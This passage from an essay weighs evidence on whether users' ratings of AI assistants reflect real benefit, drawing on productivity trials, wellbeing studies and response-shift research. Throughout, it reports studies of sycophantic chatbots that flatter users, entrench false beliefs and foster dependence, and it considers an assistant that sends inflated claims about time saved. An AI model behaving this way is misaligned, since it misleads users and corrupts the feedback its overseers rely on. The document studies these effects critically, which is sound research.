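| Evidence | What would support the higher rating | How it could appear without more benefit |
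|---|---|---|
| Continued use (behaviour) | Users stay although they have alternatives | Habit, or a false belief about time saved |
| Willingness to pay (behaviour) | Users give up money to keep it | The same false belief |
| Choosing to work unaided (behaviour) | Users who could easily work alone seldom do | Users get out of practice, so working alone becomes harder |
| Later reversal of a decision (behaviour) | Few users undo edits or cancel | Users stop checking the edits |
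| Time (outcome) | Reports take less time, including repairs | Users write shorter or more careless reports |
| Quality (outcome) | Readers who don't know how a report was written prefer it | Readers have come to like the assistant's style |
| Learning (outcome) | Users do better on tests without the assistant | Unlikely if the test is really unaided |
| Wellbeing (outcome) | Users' lives go better by their answers to questionnaires | The assistant changes how users answer |

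Behaviour has an advantage over a rating because it usually requires the user to give something up. A user who politely gives the assistant a 6 may still decline to pay for it. But she decides whether to renew her subscription using the same belief about the benefit, and the same standard, that she uses to rate it. In the earlier formula, both decisions depend on s(b(B)). If the messages have distorted her belief, her behaviour will agree with her rating because both reflect that distortion. An outcome such as the time a report takes depends more directly on B.

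The company learns more from behaviour when it conflicts with the rating. If users who give the assistant a 6 increasingly write their most important reports without it, that change is hard to attribute to a persuasive message.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People can approve of a tool that is slowing them down, as happened in a trial with software developers. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% and afterwards believed it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

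The developers overrated the tools even though nothing in the trial was meant to persuade them that the tools worked. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people also overrated an assistant on the simple tasks without anyone manipulating them. A gap between approval and outcome therefore shows that the approval is mistaken, but not that the assistant caused the mistake.

The slowdown was measured with older tools, mostly a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR tried to measure the effect of newer tools in a second trial, which began in August 2025 and had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% speed-up to a 9% slowdown) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% speed-up to a 9% slowdown).

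METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, and thinks the true effect is probably larger. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

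Such refusals are behavioural evidence, and they agree with the developers' high opinion of the tools. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison fits two explanations, since AI may make the work faster, but developers who always use it may also get out of practice at working without it. The developers in the first trial believed in a 20% gain they did not have, and some of them might have refused to give up AI too.

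People can keep using the assistant out of habit or because they are out of practice, even if it gets no better. Suppose that a year ago a user of the writing assistant took 60 minutes to write a two-page report without it and 55 minutes with it. She now takes 70 minutes without it but still 55 with it. Giving it up would add 15 minutes to each report instead of 5, so she has more reason to keep using it and to pay for it, although her reports take as long as they did a year ago.

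Researchers can also ask people what they would give up to keep a tool, as METR (2026) did in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this evidence weak, partly because answers varied so widely that some people named more than their entire estimated salary. Employers also receive much of the value of the extra work. And nobody lost any money or access, so the answers were closer to ratings than to behaviour. METR suggests actually removing some people's access for a month. That would give respondents a reason to answer carefully, but someone who wrongly believes an assistant saves her 35 minutes would still base her answer on that belief.

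However, users may know roughly where an assistant helps them even when they are wrong about how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The developers made these predictions before the tasks were randomised.

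METR later tried giving everyone the same task, so that participants could not hold back tasks they wanted to use AI for. Its pilot, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot did not compare AI with no AI, and results from one task are weak evidence about other work. But the company in the example also wants to compare a new version with an old one, and a script's running time does not depend on what anyone thinks of the assistant.

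### Outcomes that are partly opinions

A natural experiment involving Fable 5 found much less. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to the model for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had been using it with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, merged into the project within seven days. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher when the developers had access to Fable 5, with a confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Across five other model upgrades, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points for developers who switched to the newer model, with a confidence interval that also included zero.

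This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's pilot, because the merge rate has two weaknesses as a measure of benefit. Before Fable 5 came out, developers in the first group were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged, so the rate could rise by 7 points at most. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request had also merged it 95% of the time, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge mostly reflected developers' own judgement of code they had produced with AI. If the stronger model wrote better code and developers became pickier, the merge rate could stay flat while the code improved. The share of the writing assistant's suggestions that users accept would have the same weakness.

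Hua also reports which models developers used when they could choose again. In the three days before the suspension, 82% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, but only 27% did in the two weeks after access returned. Many of the developers apparently didn't miss the model enough to go back, which fits the flat merge rate. But they might also have got used to Opus 4.8 during the suspension and stayed with it out of habit, even if Fable 5 was the better tool.

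Counting people's output depends less on their opinions, but it can exaggerate the benefit. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected such a gap because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them easy. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needs one.

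METR checked a few of the most enthusiastic answers by hand. Seven respondents had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. This check applies the agreement test to only two people. The survey as a whole is also limited, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR staff and their acquaintances were much more likely to respond than strangers.

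Company figures need the same care. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of their job, so the METR researcher Kwa (2026) does not conclude from this that they did eight times as much research. He estimates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good as the old, though others at METR disagree. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software development, where coding activity rose far more than releases of finished software.

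For the writing assistant, the number of pages written would be a poor measure of outcomes. The number of reports finished would be somewhat better, but neither would show whether anybody needed the reports. A user who produces three times as many pages may mainly be creating more reading for her colleagues.

### What students believed and what they learned

Developers' estimates of the saving barely changed with experience, from 24% to 20%. Students in a later experiment did better. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use generative AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

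Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, although the evidence for this lasting gain is weaker (p = 0.068). Students in the AI group broke the rules more often during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

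After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 points. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9. Using the assistant seems to have largely corrected students' inflated expectations.

The students may have judged better than the developers because they had just taken an unaided test, which showed them how much they had retained. A developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't find out how long it would have taken without it. Users of a writing assistant that asks for a rating straight after a report are in the same position as the developers. The students' guesses were good on average, but individual students may still have been wrong, because guesses that were too high could cancel out guesses that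 were too low.

The experiment also shows that outcomes can conflict with one another. Among students who used AI, 9% had it do the work for them instead of, for example, asking it to explain things. Graders scored these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when these students wrote unaided, they scored 0.14 standard deviations below the students who had not used AI. The figures are rough because the group contained only a handful of students, who had chosen how to use AI. Still, anyone judging by the first essays alone would have concluded that AI helped these students a great deal, though their later writing showed no sign of it.

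### Benefits that users do not notice

Users might also benefit without their approval rising, and the students provide some evidence of this. Those with AI had higher test scores, but on a scale from 0 to 10 they rated their knowledge of the topic no higher than the others did, either straight after the session or a week later. However, 88% of the students who used AI called it helpful for the task.

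*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this question more directly but was too small to answer it. The study compared three versions of a WhatsApp chatbot that encouraged people to be more physically active. The versions differed in how much empathy they expressed, and participants used each one in turn over six weeks. On average, participants rated the plain version's advice as more useful than the most empathetic version's (4.06 against 3.87 on a five-point scale). But their daily steps rose by about 99 over an average week with the most empathetic version and fell by about 96 with the plain one.

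Users appeared to prefer one coach and get more exercise from another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only 13 of the 33 people who enrolled stayed long enough and answered consistently enough to be included in the analysis. The margins of error on the weekly changes in steps were more than 800 steps in both directions. Participants reported their own steps, and their average step count over the whole study was highest with the middle version.

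A company that looked only at ratings might drop a version that helped its users more. If users wrote reports faster with the new writing assistant and readers liked the reports better, a rating that stayed at 5.0 would be a poor reason to go back to the old version. The rating might not have risen because users came to take the assistant's help for granted, or spent the saved time on work they liked less.

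### Wellbeing as an outcome

Wellbeing is harder to separate from users' judgement than time or test scores are, because researchers mostly measure it by asking people how they are. The company can still learn something from it that a product rating doesn't show, since someone can like an assistant and be no happier for using it.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, which found that people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but that their wellbeing did not improve. Taking advice about one's life is stronger behavioural evidence than opening an app, because acting on bad advice can harm the person who takes it, yet even this behaviour did not bring the outcome people presumably wanted. Anderson and colleagues also point to evidence that sycophantic assistants, which agree too readily,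 make users more dependent, so flattery could raise use as well as ratings.

Heavy use can go with lower wellbeing. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The most intensive users at the start were the most likely to still be using it. People who kept up heavy use tended to have lower wellbeing at the end, after allowing for their wellbeing at the start. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which largely accounted for the association.

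The association was small. In the researchers' model, one standard deviation more use was associated with about 0.02 standard deviations less wellbeing through this route. This may not reflect harm from the chatbot. The researchers measured time with other people and final wellbeing in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from company and turned to chatbots instead. More than 60% of the original participants did not return, and the study did not test whether habit explained the continued use. Still, the findings give a reason not to assume that people who keep using a chatbot are doing well.

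In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app with an AI chatbot called Sunnie, with 486 students at three US institutions. They randomly gave some students the app for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. By the end, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also gained slightly more in belonging and resilience, and their loneliness fell faster. Their mindfulness and flourishing scores held steady while those of the waiting group declined. The trial found no effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings.

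These gains are evidence of benefit, but every outcome was a self-report, and students knew whether they had the app. The app also gave users a weekly AI-written report on their moods, which might have taught some of them to describe the same week more cheerfully. The students used the app 3.5 days a week on average, though the researchers had asked for only two. Cachia and colleagues take this as a sign of its appeal, but the app rewarded use with badges and streaks. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes it, and another advises the company and owns shares in it.

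The lack of an effect on anxiety and stress makes the positive results somewhat more believable, because students who were simply being generous towards the app would probably have reported improvements there too. Students may still have changed their standards in a more specific way. The app's exercises focus on gratitude, strengths and connection, and students may have learned to give these more attention when they answered. A measure that doesn't depend on the student's own judgement, such as how often friends saw her, would help to distinguish such a change from a real benefit.

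### Who decides which outcomes matter

A more basic problem with the agreement test is that somebody has to choose the outcomes. A developer who takes 119 minutes over a task instead of 100 may still prefer to use AI because the work is less tiring. The students who had AI reported enjoying their session 11% more than the others (p = 0.063), and some of them might care more about a pleasant hour than about 7 points on a test. A lonely person may value a chatbot's company for its own sake, even if questionnaires show no gain.

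If the company concludes that these people got no benefit, it may be replacing their idea of a good life with its own, even if it measured time or test scores perfectly. A gain in speed is a benefit only if speed matters in the user's life. Sugden's complaint about the planners who nudge Bill would apply to the company too.

Anderson and colleagues face this problem because they want AI companies to offer a mode that serves people's long-term wellbeing instead of their immediate approval. They would judge it by delayed outcomes, such as less regret and more progress towards goals. They compare a good assistant to a parent who doesn't grant a child's every request for candy, and to a therapist who doesn't accept everything a client says. The therapist is a better model than the parent for a company whose users are adults, because a client chooses to go and can leave. Users would likewise opt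 in and choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge", a "collaborator" or a "coach". The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing with users, and they could overrule it.

The company could give users a similar choice over measurement by asking them, before the new version arrives, which outcomes matter to them. Suppose a consultant and a trainee each divide 100 points among four outcomes. Some months later, a researcher scores the change in each outcome from −10 (much worse) to +10 (much better), and both users get the same scores.

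| Outcome | Measured change | Consultant's points | Trainee's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per report | +4 | 60 | 20 |
| Quality, as readers judge it | −1 | 20 | 20 |
| Writing without the assistant | −3 | 0 | 50 |
| Enjoyment of the work | +2 | 20 | 10 |
| Weighted total | | +2.6 | −0.7 |

The assistant has had the same effects on both users. Judged by their own priorities, it has helped the consultant but slightly harmed the trainee, who decided for herself that learning to write matters more than saving time. If both now rate the assistant more highly than before, the trainee's rating is the one to doubt.

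This answers much of the objection, but not all. The researcher still has to decide how much slower unaided writing must become to count as −3. The researcher can also learn about enjoyment only by asking the user, so a change in the user's standard can still affect the total through that row. Regret has the same problem, since Alice would have reported none about her diet.

People also can't name in advance what they have not yet learned to value. The writing teacher's pupil might at first have said she wanted an impressive vocabulary, and by that measure the class would have failed her. Assistants can change what people attempt, too. METR points out that measuring speed can miss cases where AI makes more valuable tasks possible. A user who asked only for faster reports might end up writing a kind of report she couldn't have written before, which takes longer but is worth more to her.

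The company could let users revise their lists, but after six months of messages about saved minutes, the trainee might revise hers to match the consultant's. The company would do better to keep both lists and score the assistant by each. If the totals agree, the change in her priorities does not affect the result. Here the same measurements give −0.7 by her old list and +2.6 by her new one, and timing more of her reports would not show which list she should use.

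## Whether assistants do change how users judge them

The trainee's two lists matter only if months of messages can change what a user cares about. If assistants rarely affect how people judge them, the company could usually trust what users say later, and the later-verdict view would work well in practice, whatever its faults in imaginary cases.

Many of the relevant experiments are easy to over-interpret, because an unhelpful assistant can win approval without changing how anyone judges it. Suppose an update makes the writing assistant call every draft excellent, and three users raise their ratings from 5 to 6. Rosa has always rated tools higher when they praise her. Karim now believes, wrongly, that the assistant has made him a much better writer. Mei used to want criticism, but after months of encouragement she prefers that instead. The update changed Karim's beliefs and Mei's standard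 of judgement, but it only gave Rosa more of the praise she already liked.

A study can find users like Rosa by showing that people approve of an assistant that doesn't help them. To find users like Karim, it has to compare what users believe about the assistant's help with what similar people who haven't used it believe. Users like Mei are even harder to find, because the study must show that people have come to rate the same help differently even though they know exactly how much help it is.

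### People often approve of flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or condemned their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. Participants rated the affirming replies as better in all three experiments, by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. They also trusted the affirming AI more and were 0.61 points more willing to consult it again.

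Cheng and colleagues had no neutral AI for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as quiet approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking being told off, rather than liking flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment, people rated a sycophantic AI's emotional support above a neutral one's, but did not rate its information and practical advice significantly higher. Like Rosa, many of these people seem to have liked the warmth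 without mistaking it for better information.

More flattery does not always bring more approval. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first assistant at 3.76 out of 5 on average, against 4.41 for the same model without special instructions. But two versions instructed to flatter, one mildly and one strongly, did not score significantly higher than the default. The default was already agreeable, siding with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time on one benchmark, where 50% would be neutral. People may want a certain amount of agreement and gain little satisfaction from more.

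Naveed and Fain also tested how often each version ended up with the right answer after a user repeatedly pushed for a wrong one. The accuracy-first assistant did so on 82% of the questions, the default on 60% and the strongest flatterer on 9%. The people who rated the assistants never saw this test, so they did not knowingly prefer the less reliable ones. They may also have disliked how the accuracy-first assistant disagreed with them, because its instructions affected its manner as well as its opinions.

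The assistants that people liked more were not detectably more persuasive. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. However, only 200 people took part in the discussions, about 50 for each assistant, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The result for writing quality is a little more certain. Emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and the confidence intervals suggest that no version's final emails differed from the default's by much more than 0.2 points.

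These figures give a rough idea of how much flattery could contribute to the 6.2. The 0.65-point gap between the accuracy-first assistant and the default is about 16% of the range of a five-point scale. The same share of a seven-point scale is about 1 point, a little less than the 1.2-point rise in the example. If the old writing assistant was blunt and the new one is as agreeable as most chatbots, users' existing liking for agreement might account for much of the rise. If the old version was already that agreeable, extra praise probably would not account for much of it.

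Extra flattery can put people off. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or share it with a stranger. Participants found an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. People can also approve of an adviser that hasn't changed their minds. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the AI advisers to be more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups.

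There is good evidence that people often prefer an agreeable assistant to one that corrects them, even when the agreeable one is no more helpful. This is a reason to distrust high ratings in general, but it is not evidence that the assistant changed the standards people judge it by.

### Ratings of real conversations

People might behave differently outside an experiment. Claude users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic, and *Who's in Charge?* analyses more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers used a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to estimate how common the problems were. The most common severe problem in that sample was a risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, which the classifier found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

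The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. Claude might confirm a false belief, such as that the user's colleagues are conspiring against her. It might make a moral judgement for her, such as that her partner is "toxic". Or it might take over a decision, often by writing a personal message that she sends unchanged. For each kind, the classifier recorded both the potential for distortion and any signs in the conversation that it had happened.

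| What Claude might distort | Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The way the classifier detected distortion may have produced part of this pattern, so the pattern doesn't necessarily show that people like this kind of help until they act on it and see the results, except when it has given them a false belief. For actions and value judgements, the signs of distortion often included regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message that Claude wrote. A user who says this is likely to click thumbs-down, while someone who was happy with a similar message they sent is harder for the classifier to spot. For false beliefs, the signs included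 statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to go with a thumbs-up.

The exception for false beliefs is still plausible, because someone who regrets a message has noticed that something went wrong, while someone who has adopted a false belief thinks she has learned something. In a group of about 50 such cases, the consequences included financial losses and damaged relationships, yet most of the users kept their false beliefs. They would still have judged the assistant favourably after the belief had done them considerable harm.

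Few people rate their conversations, and Anthropic notes that those who do are more likely to rate notably good or bad ones. This can make approval differ between two kinds of conversation that users like equally. Suppose users are pleased with 600 out of every 1,000 conversations about work, and the same share of conversations about their private lives. After conversations about work, 2% of pleased users and 2% of displeased users leave a rating, giving 12 thumbs up and 8 thumbs down, or 60% approval. After conversations about private life, pleased users are more moved to respond, so 4% of them leave a rating, while displeased users still do so 2% of the time. That gives 24 thumbs up and 8 thumbs down, or 75% approval.

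Single transcripts also don't show what the user thought a month earlier or later, or how she would have rated a different reply to the same question. The researchers could therefore see that people approved of some conversations that risked misleading them, but not whether using Claude had changed how those people judge it. Users had usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, so many may have wanted this kind of help from the start.

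### Using AI can make people overrate it

*The efficiency-gain illusion* provides more direct evidence about beliefs. It reports three studies with 2,691 people in total, on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding a few numbers or finding a spelling mistake. In the second study, one group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did them. The first group expected AI to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved the second group 7.5 seconds. On the easier tasks, people took about ten seconds longer with AI.

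People predicted their unaided times fairly well but greatly underestimated how long they would need with AI. They seem to have overlooked the time spent writing the prompt, which on average took longer than waiting for the answer and reading it. They were also more optimistic about AI than about human help. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people expected help from another, highly intelligent participant to save them only about 11 seconds.

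The third study, with 592 people, tested whether using AI reduces or increases such overestimates. The researchers randomly assigned some people to do two tasks with AI and others to do two alone, while a third group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had worked alone used AI about as much as those who had filled in the questionnaire, so the difference seems to come from using AI rather than from practising without it.

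Participants who had started with AI also agreed less strongly that working alone had been faster. People who chose AI in this part of the study did take about seven seconds longer than those who didn't, so using AI weakened a correct belief. It didn't reverse that belief, since participants in general still agreed that working alone was faster. Using AI had no significant effect on what people believed about effort.

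Nobody had set out to persuade these participants. The AI only answered their questions, yet two short tasks shifted their beliefs slightly in its favour. If the same happens over months of use, some of the rise to 6.2 could come from users increasingly overestimating how much the assistant helps them, even among those who ignored the messages.

However, the researchers measured the change only minutes after the first tasks, and they acknowledge that people may have chosen AI again out of inertia. They also asked about speed after participants had chosen, so some may have been justifying their choice. The result is good evidence that using AI can change beliefs about its benefit in the short term, but it comes from one experiment and doesn't show how long the change lasts.

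### Changing beliefs about other things

An assistant can also raise its own rating by changing what users believe about themselves or the world. In the live conversations in Cheng and colleagues' study, people who talked to the affirming AI were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, when participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

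Someone who becomes surer that she was right has a new reason to think well of the AI that said so. Her approval rests partly on a belief the AI strengthened, though she may not have thought about the AI's quality. A writing assistant that tells users their drafts are excellent could have the same effect. A user who believes the praise will think the assistant judges writing well, and she may stop looking for the faults that would have shown her the praise was wrong.

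In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found similar effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, but thought the ones that challenged them were highly biased.

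Hedrih describes the third experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). Some chatbots offered facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. Rathje and colleagues concluded that people's attitudes changed because of one-sided facts, while they enjoyed the conversations because of the validation. If this applies more widely, removing compliments from an assistant might lower its ratings without making it any less misleading.

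The effect on self-image is less certain than the effect on attitudes. After three weeks of conversations about personal matters, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were no more likely to rate themselves above the average person than people who had talked to a neutral one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the strongest evidence that a flattering assistant need not distort judgement. Each participant faced ten of 30 decision problems. For each one, they said which way they were leaning, then decided either without a chatbot or after talking to an ordinary or an especially sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had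 expected such conversations to push people further in the direction they already favoured. The especially sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect of this kind, but it did not push people further apart than they were without a chatbot.

The chatbot's information seems to have outweighed its bias. On problems with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations, and their confidence that they had made the best decision rose by 0.14. On average, their greater accuracy gave them some reason to be more confident.

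This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared two chatbots with each other rather than with no chatbot. The subject matter also differed, and people have much more pride at stake in an argument with a friend than in an investment problem. A writing assistant could be in either situation. Someone who wants a correct figure for a report may treat it as a source of information, while someone who asks whether her essay is any good may be hoping for a particular answer.

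### When experience makes people more accurate

Experience with an AI can correct people's beliefs about it as well as inflate their opinion of it, so the most experienced users are not necessarily the most mistaken. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants completed 50 trials with an AI that showed how confident it was in each answer. For some participants its confidence was a fair guide, but for others it was too high, too low or reversed, so that a confident answer was more likely to be wrong. Participants' accuracy rose in every group. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, it rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 42% to 69% with reversed confidence.

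People can learn that an AI is more confident when it is wrong only if they find out which answers were right. Participants in the third study in *The efficiency-gain illusion* and developers in METR's first trial had no comparable feedback, because they never did the same task both with and without AI.

People who learn to judge their own performance more accurately may still follow bad advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) describes a tutorial that helped people assess how well they did on logical reasoning problems. Among those who had misjudged themselves at first, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But the tutorial had no detectable effect on how often people answered correctly when the AI misled them. Similarly, a user might learn that she tends to overestimate how well she writes with an assistant and still accept its bad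 suggestions.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. The weekly users may have learned through practice to get more out of a chatbot, but they may also have differed from other people before they ever used one.

### What assistants say about their own usefulness

The messages about saved minutes appear to give the writing assistant's user a comparison that she, like METR's developers, otherwise lacks. Accurate messages could do for her what the unaided test did for the Middlebury students. But she has little to check them against if they are inflated, and a precise figure such as 25 minutes may convince her more than her own vague impression.

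None of the experiments described here tested such messages. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* the AI only helped with the tasks, and in the sycophancy experiments the chatbots agreed with people or praised them, but the chatbots did not praise their own work. It is therefore uncertain how far a product can raise users' opinion of it by telling them how useful it has been.

Cheng and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that users could protect themselves by discounting the messages as they would an advertisement. In one of their experiments, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less and thought it was of lower quality. Yet affirming replies affected their view of the dispute about as much as they affected the other participants' view.

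But participants in that experiment could not look up an answer to the conflicts. Users can more easily test a claim about saved time, at least if they are willing to write a few reports without help. How much the messages matter may depend on how many users do this.

### Thin evidence for a changed standard

The experiments on beliefs suggest that users like Karim exist, but there is much less evidence that assistants produce users like Mei. The ten-minute conversations in *Deflecting the Value Compass* shifted the values people reported, but the shift soon faded and was not about what people wanted from an assistant.

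*Who's in Charge?* used a classifier on 1.5 million Claude conversations and detected no case in which Claude had actually distorted a user's value judgements. This is weak reassurance, because a user whose values have changed may not express any regret for the classifier to detect.

The closest evidence comes from a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,364 people. Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and others had no AI. By the end, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real social lives than those in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them.

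People reported about as much contact and understanding as before but seem to have thought less of it, which is roughly what we would expect if their standard had changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI can raise the standard by which people judge their friends and families. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction.

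The researchers did not ask participants what they expected from a good conversation, so the higher bar is an inference. The difference in satisfaction was small, and they had preregistered this measure as exploratory. Another possible explanation is that participants came to think worse of the people they had discussed. A separate experiment with 1,099 people found no sign of this, but it tested only one conversation.

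Even if the inference is right, it concerns how people judge their friends, not the assistant. Higher standards could also lower the assistant's own ratings. A user who gets used to instant edits may give a 5 to help they would once have given a 6. In that case, the rise from 5.0 to 6.2 would understate how much the new version had improved.

In the trial, participants found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one, but neither group's helpfulness ratings rose over the three weeks. The only rating that rose was how well people felt the AI understood them. If the sycophantic AI had been leading people to value its kind of help more, its helpfulness ratings might have risen too.

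On this evidence, the company should worry first about false beliefs. But the trial lasted only three weeks, and its AIs kept no memory of earlier conversations. An assistant that remembers what each user likes and adapts to it for a year could have a larger effect on users' standards.

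## How a study could separate benefit from a changed standard

A study of an assistant that shapes how users judge it would have to detect a change in users' standards that they may not notice themselves. Researchers in management, education and medicine have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because they too depend on people's ratings of things that outsiders can't easily measure.

### Three ways a rating can change

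In 1976 the management scholar Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues examined programmes meant to improve how organisations work. Employees usually filled in a questionnaire before and after such a programme, and evaluators took the difference in answers as its effect. Golembiewski and his colleagues argued that this difference could come from three kinds of change. In alpha change, the thing people are rating changes but their scale does not. In beta change, people have also recalibrated parts of the scale. In gamma change, they have redefined what they are rating. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984) quotes the original definitions.

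Suppose employees rate how open their manager is at two different times. Between the ratings, the manager may have become more open, which is alpha change. The employees may have become stricter about how much openness deserves a 4 out of 5, which is beta change. Or they may have started to count admitting mistakes as openness, when they used to count only sharing news, which is gamma change.

Education researchers came across the problem separately. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before, but said in interviews that it had done them good. Howard and colleagues suggested that the course had changed participants' standard for dogmatism, so they noticed more of it in themselves.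 They called this a "response shift".

The idea became important in medicine because patients with life-threatening diseases sometimes report that their quality of life is stable or improving. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz combined the earlier work into an account of three kinds of response shift. The patient examples below come from Vanier and colleagues.

| Kind of response shift | Example from medicine | Example with a writing assistant |
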